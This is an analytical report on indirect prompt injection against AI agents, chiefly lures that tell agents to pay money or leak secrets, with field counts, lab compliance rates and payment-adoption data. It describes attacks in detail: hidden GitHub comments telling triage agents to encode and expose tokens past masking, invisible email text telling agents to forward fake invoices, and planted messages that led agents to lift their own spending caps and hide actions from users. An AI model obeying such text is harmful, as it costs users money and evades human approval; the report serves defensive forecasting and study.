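Nakibly and Babo checked their 43 attacks again on 10 November 2026. The hidden text was still intact in 34 of them, or 79%. Eight items had disappeared, but seven of those belonged to the account behind the June batch, whose owner had deleted the repositories. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the item. Others had closed the issue, which marks it as finished but leaves its text where any agent can read it.

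Google's 32% increase compares the total number of malicious pages in different editions of Common Crawl, each of which includes old pages as well as new ones. Suppose an edition contained 100 malicious pages, and attackers then added 11 a month and nobody removed any. Three months later there would be 133, an increase of a third, even though attackers had not become more active.

The lifespan of injections on the open web is harder to measure. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of their affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. The sample excluded pages whose owners had removed the text before October 2025, so this figure is not the share of injections that survive for a year. When the team revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections placed in ordinary page elements were gone, some of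 them probably because a job advertisement or other listing had expired.

Whether a forecaster should use the stock or the flow depends on how agents come across the text. An agent that sorts new issues typically reads each one shortly after someone files it, so the flow of new attacks matters most. An agent that searches the web for documentation may find a page that is two years old, so the stock matters too. The stock of payment lures could matter a great deal on the day a large vendor lets its agents buy things, because every old lure still online could start to work without further effort by the attacker.

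### Lures that ask for money

Security companies have found several web pages with instructions telling agents to make payments, but they list individual cases without saying how many pages they searched. Besides the fake runners' blog, Unit 42 described a page that tells agents to subscribe to a software service's "pro plan", a site offering 3D models that tells them to donate through Stripe, and two related sites that tell them to send $5,000 through PayPal.

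Two of the ten cases in Sewani's list also involve payment. The first is on one of the same PayPal sites, so adding the two companies' totals would count it twice. The second asks for a donation in a page's metadata, with a link to Stripe. Without duplicates, these lists and the network of sites that Zscaler traced come to about 15 websites, probably run by no more than five people or groups.

In another case, the lead developer of a GitHub project put a coded message in its README telling any language model that read it to buy the "BETA" cryptocurrency token. Nakibly and Babo classified this as an attack on visitors, even though the developer was writing in the project's own repository.

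Some of these lures, such as a company pushing agents towards its own subscription or a website asking them for donations, are closer to aggressive marketing than to theft, although a user whose agent obeyed would still lose money. The demand for $5,000 is more blatant, and Sewani argues that its exact amount and step-by-step directions show that whoever wrote it meant agents to carry it out. But a sum that large would exceed many spending limits, and a prankster could have written the same text. The sites behind the fake licence offer are the best evidence of a sustained attempt to make money, because someone created several cover stories and kept the scheme going for months.

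Unit 42 also broke down the injections it detected by purpose. The largest groups were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). It gave no total, so these percentages can't be converted into counts. The mix is also very different from that in Common Crawl, where Khodayari and colleagues put only 157 of 15,387 injections, about 1%, in their category for destructive or similar commands. Differences in detection methods and choice of pages probably explain much of the gap, so neither set of percentages is a reliable estimate for the web as a whole.

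### Email

Email-security companies see messages that web crawls can't reach, but they don't all define prompt injection the same way. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an injection "direct" if it tries to make an agent do something and "indirect" if it tries to make an AI security filter approve a harmful message. Both are indirect under the definition used here, because the instruction arrives in content from a stranger.

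Some of the examples that Sublime Security counts as indirect prompt injection contain no instruction for an agent to obey. In one, the attacker hid text from an unrelated newsletter in a scam email, apparently hoping that a filter would judge the email harmless. A security specialist described emails with similar padding in an interview with IT Brew, and reported seeing "a few dozen" unique cases in one week but had not seen the trick work.

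Attempts to fool filters seem to have come first. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text telling a language model to classify the message as benign. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 such attempts still made up almost all the prompt injections Sublime was seeing.

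*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign with a different target, which Sublime observed on 22 October 2026. The emails carried fake invoices for about $88,000 and went mostly to companies' financial controllers. They appeared to come from the recipient's chief executive or a co-founder, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also contained invisible instructions for any AI agent reading the message to forward it, with the invoice attached, to an address in the company's accounts-payable department.

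The agent did not need authority to pay, because it only had to forward an email, and a person or an automated system in accounts payable might then make the payment. The fraudsters would have lost very little by adding the hidden text, since the visible message could still deceive a human reader. Earlier the same month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

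Trent gives no figure for the size of the October campaign. For comparison, *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a single August campaign against people, in which fraudsters sent more than a million emails asking accounts departments for payments of nearly $50,000. If even a small share of such emails contained hidden instructions, agents that read company mailboxes could encounter such instructions far more often than agents that browse the web.

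### Whether attackers plant lures ahead of permission

The break-even calculation in the previous section suggested that planting a payment lure can be worthwhile before many agents can pay. If attackers act on this incentive, payment lures should appear early, be cheap, and be addressed to any agent that reads them.

Attackers appear to have planted payment lures on the open web before many agents had permission to spend money. Unit 42 had found several by March 2026, and some widely available agents, such as Anthropic's Chrome extension, are still not allowed to make purchases. Most of the lures are instructions for any AI system reading the page to follow a payment link. The evidence is not conclusive, because some users had already connected agents to accounts that could spend money, and nobody has matched the date of each lure with the dates on which different agents gained permission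 to pay.

The GitHub attacks are evidence for the opposite. The most common goal, in 19 of the 43 cases, was to steal secrets, and many of the targeted agents already had some. In 24 cases the attacker addressed a particular kind of agent that the project was running, such as one that sorts issues. In nine, the hidden text named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's configuration.

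One of the gemini-cli attacks shows how much preparation this can involve. The issue looked like an ordinary crash report but contained hidden text addressed to the agent that looks for duplicate issues. The text told the agent to use its command tool to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it, and to encode the token so that GitHub's automatic filter would not recognise and mask it. An attacker could not have written these instructions before Google set up the agent, and would have had little reason to try.

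Attackers may be doing more of this kind of research. In the study's list of all 43 attacks, 15 of the 17 from July to September 2026 addressed a specific kind of agent, compared with nine of the 15 earlier attacks outside the June batch. The numbers are small, and the records from before June come from an incomplete archive, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

Elsewhere, attackers also tried to influence decisions that companies had already begun to hand over to AI systems. They were targeting AI email filters by September 2025. In December 2025 Unit 42 found a page selling dubious "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. Planted instructions aimed at agents that manage mailboxes became prominent only later.

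Attackers seem to put up general lures that take little effort at any time, but to wait until a target has something worth taking when they have to study it first. The fake licence offer falls in between, since it was open to any agent but may have been priced with spending limits in mind.

The GitHub pattern may also reflect the work of security researchers seeking rewards. Several of the target projects pay people for reporting security flaws. Researchers need a working system to test, so they would target agents with the necessary permissions even if thieves did not. Among the 35 attacks whose authors still had accounts, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time, and only two were less than a month old. Researchers would be expected to use established accounts, although criminals can use them too. It is also unusually easy to see what an agent is allowed to do on GitHub, because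 many projects publish the relevant files. Someone planting instructions on an ordinary website usually has no way to check an agent's permissions.

Finding another general lure on the open web should therefore change a forecast of payment losses very little. A lure that named one shopping agent's checkout tool, or asked for slightly less than that agent's default spending limit, would be a much better leading indicator.

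A market in ready-made tools would be another useful sign, because sellers need customers who expect to profit. There is little evidence of one so far. Sewani sees signs of a shared toolkit in the similar wording on different sites. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they found, but they saw no evidence of coordination, and people copying a popular joke would produce the same pattern. Google found a promotional injection that seemed to come from automated marketing software, which suggests that there is a commercial tool for influencing AI recommendations, but not that there is one for theft.

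None of these reports describes a criminal kit for sale. This is only weak evidence that no such kit exists, because the researchers searched web pages, code repositories and emails, and criminals are more likely to advertise their tools in private forums.

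## Laboratory tests of whether agents obey planted instructions

Researchers can directly measure how often an agent obeys planted instructions by showing it lures and recording what it does. Published rates range from zero to more than 50%. Much of the variation comes from the choice of lures. Some researchers replay lures that people had already planted, while others let attackers revise their text until the agent obeys it.

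### Replaying lures found in the wild

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct injections from their web collection and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs: plain text with the formatting code removed, the full HTML, the raw response from the server, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection.

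The models obeyed the planted instructions in 3.9% of the plain-text runs, 1.1% of the runs with HTML or snapshots, and 0.2% of those with raw responses. On plain text, small models obeyed in 8.0% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Most of the injections were in parts of the page that human visitors never see. A model that receives the HTML can tell that the text was hidden, but in plain text the injection looks like any other sentence. The format in which a developer gives pages to an agent can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

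Some of the low rates reflect failed runs rather than resistance to the planted instructions. About 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw-response runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model. Excluding these runs would raise the HTML rate only to about 1.4%. But the small models, which followed planted instructions most often, also failed most often, so the real difference between formats may be smaller than the measured one.

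These rates are hard to apply to the few injections on the web that attempt theft. A model that supplies random numbers when told to might still refuse to send money, and the models in this test had no tools for sending it. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's answer doesn't prove that the agent resisted.

Nakibly and Babo tested lures closer to theft. They gave the 43 attacks from their GitHub study to five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, such as one that sorts new issues. It had four tools, including one for running commands, which all recorded the model's requests without carrying them out. Each model responded once to each attack.

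Four of the models never obeyed the planted instructions. The smallest and fastest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, obeyed them in eight of the 43 attacks (19%). These were four of the eight attacks that tried to forge the agent's verdict on an issue and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Nakibly and Babo point out that small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue, so the weakest models may end up doing some of the work most exposed to attack.

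The 19% is uncertain because the sample is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 33%. The 43 attacks include 11 copies of a single issue, none of which Luna obeyed. Counting those copies as one attack would raise the rate to eight out of 33, or 24%. For each model that obeyed none of the 43 attacks, the results are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Some of the resistance consisted of refusing to answer, which blocks the attack but leaves the issue unsorted. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16.

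Nakibly and Babo then repeated the test after removing HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display when it shows an issue. No model obeyed the planted instructions. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had searched only for hidden text, so removing the comments removed the attacks. The result supports using such a filter against these 43 lures, but the test didn't cover instructions that an attacker writes in plain view.

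Zscaler's test of the fake licence page was also a replay, but it covered many models and only one lure.

### Letting attackers adapt

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions with cash prizes to study how well agents resist people who keep trying to attack them, which replays cannot show. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025.

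The competition had 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Contestants controlled part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. They could see the conversation up to that point, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and could revise their text after seeing the agent's response. In most scenarios, they also had to get the agent to hide the action from the user in its final answer.

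Contestants succeeded against all 13 models. Their success rate per attempt averaged 3.2%, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, they succeeded at least once in all of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 against Opus 4.5.

These rates are too low for forecasting incidents because they leave out harmful actions where the agent's final answer didn't meet the requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in about 2%, but only about half of Gemini's cases also met those requirements. A payment to a thief is a loss whether or not the agent mentions it, so the higher figures are closer to a compliance rate. The concealed cases are more relevant to the detection rate, because a user who reads a normal-looking answer has little reason to check.

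In another respect the rates are probably too high. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound, because real attackers rarely see an agent's conversation or know which tools it has. But the rates are averages over every attempt, including clumsy ones, and a criminal who can test attacks in private will plant only the best. Attempts against Opus 4.5 almost always failed. However, when the researchers reran some successful attacks, each against the Claude or GPT model it had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time.

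Successful attacks also carried over to other models. The researchers ran 2,679 of them against every model, and success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model, but those that had worked on the Qwen model never succeeded against Opus 4.5. Someone who plants a web page can't choose which model will read it, so an attack that works on the most resistant model is especially valuable.

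Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It includes unintended payments among the harmful actions.

Newer models have done better, according to their developers' system cards, which describe a model's testing before release. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, calls that model its most robust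 yet on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers.

Not all companies publish attack success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no figures comparable to those from an outside test, in which attackers' success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation. In that test, users tried to talk the model out of its own rules rather than planting instructions, but the result shows how much a single-attempt figure can leave out.

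### Agents that can lift their own spending limits

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, combined parts of both designs. It tested whether planted messages could lead agents with access to money and passwords to get around a rule that required human approval.

In one setting, an assistant was asked to summarise a user's email and also controlled a cryptocurrency wallet with a $10 spending cap. To protect the cap, Circle, the company behind the wallet, emailed the owner a one-time passcode whenever someone tried to change it, but the assistant could read that email. In a second setting, an email assistant with a web browser could reset the user's Amazon password in a similar way. In the third, a programming agent was forbidden to open a file of credentials but could still run commands.

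The researchers tested ten small and medium-sized models released between April and July 2026, running each model 50 times in each setting. The agents had standing instructions to obey only the user. For each setting, the researchers used an automated search to produce one sequence of planted messages. One language model wrote and revised the messages while another scored their progress. The researchers then used each sequence on all ten models, as a criminal might in a mass email campaign.

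The attack on the spending cap and the theft of credentials each worked at least once on seven of the ten models, and the account takeover worked on five. The Qwen and DeepSeek models were the most vulnerable, and none of the attacks worked on a Claude model. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) cited a social media post by a research initiative in reporting that nine out of ten models had lifted their spending caps, but the paper's figure is seven.

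Neither number is a compliance rate. A model counts as one of the seven if it obeys at least once in 50 runs, and a model that obeys only 2% of the time has a 64% chance of doing that.

In most runs, the researchers stopped once the agent had removed the cap or reset the password. They let DeepSeek V4 Pro complete each attack once. In one run it sent $1,000 to an address the researchers had specified, and in the other it bought a $500 camera. The researchers arranged both payments, but the runs show that an agent can go from reading an email to spending money.

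The study also shows a weakness in treating safeguards as a separate factor. The agent could raise its own spending limit because its owner had also let it read the passcodes. A forecaster would need to know how many users grant both permissions, not just how many set a cap. After the researchers reported the problem, Circle warned users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email.

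### Why the results differ

The tests differ in what they count as well as in how they choose lures.

| Test | Lures | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues, plain text | 100 found on the web | Summaries in which the model followed the injection | 3.9% |
| Nakibly and Babo | 43 found on GitHub | Attacks that the model at least partly carried out | 0% for four models, 19% for one |
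| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | Written and revised by contestants | Attempts that met all the scenario's conditions, usually including concealment | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Dziemian and colleagues, reruns | Only attacks that had already succeeded | Attacks that succeeded on the model tested | 2.5% to 53%, depending on the model |
| Breckenridge and colleagues, spending cap | Tuned by automated search | Models that obeyed at least once in 50 runs | Seven of ten |

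The competition's average success rate of 3.2% per attempt is slightly lower than the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues found with ordinary web injections. The contestants tried much harder, but they also asked for much more harmful actions, and most of their attempts were failed drafts. The advantage of adapting an attack appears once the attacker discards the failed attempts.

Replays are better for forecasting losses over the next few months from lures that are already online. Nobody has tuned most of those lures to a current model, and their writers usually could not have known which agents would read them. Applying the 50% rerun rate to existing web pages would greatly overestimate the danger.

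Competitions and automated searches are more useful for forecasting what would happen after a large vendor lets its agents make payments, because attackers would then have a reason to spend weeks on a lure. If payment agents read 1,000 lures a month and obeyed 1% of them, they would attempt ten payments. If attackers switched to lures that worked 20% of the time, the same models reading the same number of lures would attempt 200. These adaptive tests suggest that an increase of this size is possible, but they don't show how quickly criminals would achieve it without the view of the agent's conversation that contestants had.

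A forecaster could start from the success rates of replayed attacks and move towards those of adaptive attacks as evidence appears that attackers are tuning their attacks to particular agents. The GitHub attacks that named a particular agent's tools are an early example of such tuning.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

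1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, the formula gives an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. It is useful for estimating whether any incidents will occur, or whether a persistent attacker will eventually beat a particular target. An estimate of how many incidents will occur should instead use the expected number of successes, kp, which is two in 100 attempts.

Repeated attack attempts are often not independent of one another. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would imply 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

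One explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks could never succeed in 37% of the benchmark's scenarios, and each attempt had a 7.5% chance in the rest. The success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit too, so this doesn't prove that over a third of them were safe. But it shows how the success rate can level off well below 100% even after many attempts.

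The competition results have a similar pattern. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, contestants would be expected to succeed at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. They did not spread their attempts evenly across scenarios, which could explain part of the difference.

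The same problem arises when estimating a single-attempt rate from a rate over many attempts. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts would imply about 0.13% per attempt if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. If attacks succeeded easily in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the single-attempt rate could be close to 2.0%. The single-attempt rate is the relevant one for a web page that each agent reads once, and the published figure leaves it uncertain by a factor of about 15.

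Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker, because a contestant who learns from each failure has a better chance on the twentieth attempt than on the first. But a company may block an account after a few suspicious messages, so an attacker who needs 100 attempts may not get to make them all.

When agents that share a model read the same malicious instructions, their responses are correlated. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of obeying, about ten would obey, and almost certainly at least one would. If instead the model either always or never falls for a given email, and 1% of emails fool it, then in 99 campaigns out of 100 no agent obeys, and in the other one all thousand do. The average is still ten agents per campaign, but a forecaster who had watched 50 campaigns fail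 might conclude that the threat was negligible.

### Estimating rare behaviour from small tests

A model can pass every laboratory test and still regularly obey planted instructions in use. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. Agents that obeyed only one in 1,000 planted instructions would still obey 100 a month if they read 100,000 in that time.

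*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a method for using a small test to estimate risks across a much larger set of queries. The method estimates the probability that each test query will make the model misbehave, rather than recording only whether it does. Two queries might both produce safe answers when tested, even though one has a one in a million chance of producing an unsafe answer and the other has a one in 500 chance. The method uses the pattern among the riskiest test queries to predict the highest probability of misbehavior for any query in the larger set.

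Researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of rare floods, suggests that a plot of the logarithm of the share of queries above each score against the score should be roughly a straight line at the highest scores. Researchers can fit a line to the riskiest queries in their test and extend it to rarer ones.

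Suppose a developer tests 1,000 combinations of a lure and a task. In the riskiest tenth, the agent has at least a one in 10,000 chance of obeying the lure, and in the riskiest hundredth at least one in 1,000. If p is that minimum chance, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, between the riskiest tenth and the riskiest hundredth. If this trend continues, −ln p falls by a quarter of its remaining value each time the combinations become ten times rarer. The agent would then have about a 5% chance of obeying in the riskiest combination in 100,000, and about 11% in the riskiest in a million. Running each of the 1,000 combinations once would probably have produced no more than a few successful attacks.

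Jones and colleagues used the method to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, across up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Applying it to payment agents would be harder. Researchers can calculate the probability that a model would produce a specific piece of text, but an agent may reach a payment through many different sequences of steps. Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by running the agent repeatedly takes tens of thousands of runs for each lure.

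The method also assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test. This is reasonable for lures that people scatter around the web without tuning them, but it fails when an attacker searches for the worst case, because every agent might then see the riskiest combination in a million.

### From the laboratory to the field

Every test above starts with the agent already reading planted instructions, so the encounter rate is 100%. The rate on GitHub is far lower. The issues and pull requests from September 2026 included four attacks. If GPT-5.6 Luna had read every issue and pull request once and obeyed attacks at its laboratory rate of 19%, the expected number of obeyed attacks would have been about 0.8.

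As in Zscaler's test, the researchers chose the agents' permissions. Breckenridge and colleagues gave a wallet to an email assistant, and Nakibly and Babo gave a tool for running commands to an agent that sorts issues.

Tests of models often leave out safeguards, which can matter more than the model. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks written by people against 14 models, with and without a separate check on who could receive payments. In the scenarios that restricted recipients, the models alone made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 trials, or about 0.2%. With the check, they made none in 69,297 trials, while 25,370 permitted payments still went through. The attacks were messages sent to the agent rather than instructions planted in a page, but a check on the recipient should work the same way against both. It would not have stopped a payment to a dishonest seller whom the rules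 allowed.

A count of zero in 69,297 trials does not show that the true rate is zero. If the trials were all independent, the true rate would very probably be below 0.0043%. But they came from only 790 original attack sessions, and counting by session raises that upper limit to 0.38%.

Tests of finished products would narrow this gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public contest, again run by Gray Swan, that pays people who find injections that work on production agents, including the software around the model that customers use. The results should reflect the model together with at least some of the safeguards, although contestants will still choose what the agent reads.

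How often agents obey planted instructions also depends on the mix of models in use. In the *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks in which someone tried to cheat a paying agent, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, passed two. Most of the tricks were repeat charges and inflated prices rather than planted instructions, but a similar gap could exist for lures. Suppose one model never obeys lures and handles 90% of payment tasks, while a cheaper model obeys 20% of lures and handles the rest. The average compliance rate is then 2%. If firms gave the cheaper model half of all tasks to save money, the average would rise to 10% without either model changing.

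Any measured rate also goes out of date quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. New attackers could design attacks specifically for Gemini 3 Pro.

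Older models can also stay in use after a better one appears. When a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the system can pass it to Opus 4.8, which was easier to attack than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test. Anthropic included this fallback in its own injection tests of Fable 5.1. A forecaster who applied the newest model's attack success rate to every agent would miss these fallbacks and the many developers who have not yet upgraded.

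## Data on what agents are allowed to do

Researchers who test agents in a laboratory choose the agents' permissions themselves, but a forecaster estimating exposure needs to know which permissions people have granted in practice. For payments, the ideal figure would be how many tasks agents with payment authority carry out each month, with a separate total for agents that can pay without asking for approval. No company publishes this figure, and some of the available substitutes are much closer to it than others.

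| Measure, from furthest to closest | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol announcements | Agents could pay in a particular way | Whether anyone uses it |
| Partner counts | Companies are interested or have built a connection | Whether their customers use it |
| Surveys of willingness | What people say they would let an agent do | What they do let it do |
| Visits and sales influenced by AI | People use AI to choose products | Who pays |
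| Purchases made by agents | Agents have authority to pay and use it | Tasks in which an agent could have paid but did not |
| Purchases made without approval each time | Agents pay with nobody checking | The same unpaid tasks |

Even the last two measures differ from exposure. An agent with a payment card might compare prices in 20 tasks and buy something in only one of them, but it could read a lure in any of the 20. Exposure also includes purchases that a person must approve, but a forecaster should calculate these separately because the approver will stop some of the payments that lures would otherwise cause.

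### What the payment protocols allow

A payment protocol is a shared set of technical rules that lets an agent, a seller and a payment company deal with each other. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, describes four. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects an AI assistant to merchants so that a user can buy something within a conversation. The other two, MPP and x402, are mainly for software that buys data or computing from other software.

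To make a purchase through x402, the buyer's software requests something from a server, which replies with a price and the code 402, which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for "Payment Required". The software repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator then checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, almost always in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. No person approves any of these steps. MPP allows something similar through "sessions", which Dune describes as a spending limit authorised at the start, followed by a stream of small payments.

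The card networks have concentrated on identifying agents and limiting what they can spend. Visa has a protocol for recognising trusted agents and, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a directory of agents and merchants it has verified. Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay. Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2026 and planned to let users set spending caps, approval thresholds and limits on which merchants an agent could pay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

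None of this shows how much approval a typical purchase needs, because that usually depends on the wallet or app. The x402 protocol doesn't require human approval for payments, but CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* argues that approval steps in people's wallets still prevent many agents from paying on their own. A proof of authorisation under AP2 could mean either that the user agreed to one basket of goods or that they agreed to anything under $50.

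ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, shows how much an agent's permissions depend on the app. It is initially available to US subscribers on the Pro plan, through personal agents called dots. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The real card number stays hidden from the agent.

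*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet as letting agents pay within limits that the customer sets. That is closer to OpenAI's plan than to what it launched. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time (Reuters, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*, 2026).

### Partners, surveys and visits

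Visa has signed up more than 100 companies to connect agents to its network, and more than 150 card issuers are testing payments by agents, according to Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer. These figures show that banks and technology companies are preparing, but a partner with no customers counts as much as one with millions.

In the x402 market, where sellers list services for agents to buy, the number of listings greatly overstates adoption. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined a catalogue that in June 2026 had 25,163 listings accepting payment on Base, a blockchain developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The listings had only 811 distinct recipients between them. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249, or about one for every 100 listings, had earned at least $10.

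Surveys at least gather the views of the people who would grant the permission. *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026) reports a May 2026 Harris Poll in which 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 72% had used an AI assistant to discover products. Trust in AI payments rose to 61% when Visa secured them. Visa commissioned the survey and sells that service, so it had a reason to highlight the 61% figure. The size of the increase also suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

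People's trust in agents is an imperfect guide to what they will allow agents to do. Someone may trust an agent with a payment card but have no use for an agent, and a customer who has doubts may still press "allow" because they are in a hurry.

Figures about AI's influence on shopping are larger but less relevant. Salesforce forecast $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for the week around Black Friday (The Agile Brand Guide, *Salesforce Data*, 2026), about 21% of the $357 billion it predicted in total spending (Hale, *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen*, 2026). Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that visits to US retail sites from AI services were up 91% on the previous year. Someone who asks a chatbot about televisions and then buys one on the shop's own site could add to either figure without giving an agent any authority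 to pay.

### Agents' purchases in the 2026 holiday season

Forter, a fraud-prevention company, counts only orders that an agent placed itself. According to its *Agentic BFCM* (2026), such orders on its network from 26 to 30 November were 197 times the level in the 2025 peak season, when there were almost none.

Two estimates of agents' share of all orders differ by a factor of about 25. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%, while *美国黑五消费* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives 0.4%. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the marketing company Accenture Song, said agents made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

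Huxiu reports that agents placed 0.4% of orders and accounted for 0.2% of spending, but these shares don't fit its average order values of about $217 for agents and $98 for ordinary shoppers. At those averages, 0.4% of orders would be about 0.9% of spending. The two shares probably come from different sets of orders.

Forter approved $9.9 billion of purchases over the five days, or roughly 100 million orders at $98 each. Agents would have placed about 16,000 of them at Manic's rate and 400,000 at Huxiu's. That leaves the estimate of exposure uncertain by a factor of 25, even though completed purchases should be one of the easier things to measure in this subject.

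Much of the growth came from Muse, the personal agent that Meta introduced in September 2026. Forter first detected it in the week of 21 September, and by the last week of November it was placing 53% of all agents' orders on the network. The total that week was 16 times as high as in the first week of September. Without Muse, it would have been about 7.5 times as high, assuming that Muse's users would not have used another agent instead. Some of that smaller rise reflects Black Friday. An adoption curve fitted to the summer's data could not have predicted Muse's arrival.

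Muse also changed how agents pay. Agents that use ACP or Google's similar protocol, UCP, can buy only from shops that support that protocol. Muse and several other agents use a shop's ordinary web pages and fill in the card details as a person would. The share of agents' orders on Forter's network that went through shops' own pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% by late November. Some of this rise may have happened because Forter got better at recognising these agents, which look much like other automated browsers.

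An agent that can fill in an ordinary checkout form could pay any site that has one, including a fraudulent site. Zscaler's fake licence page linked to that kind of checkout. A protocol that accepted only approved shops would have prevented an agent from paying there, even if the page had convinced it.

Over the 90 days to 29 November, 46% of agents' orders were for $50 to $200, and 28% were for more. A thief could therefore ask for far more than $3 without the payment standing out among these orders.

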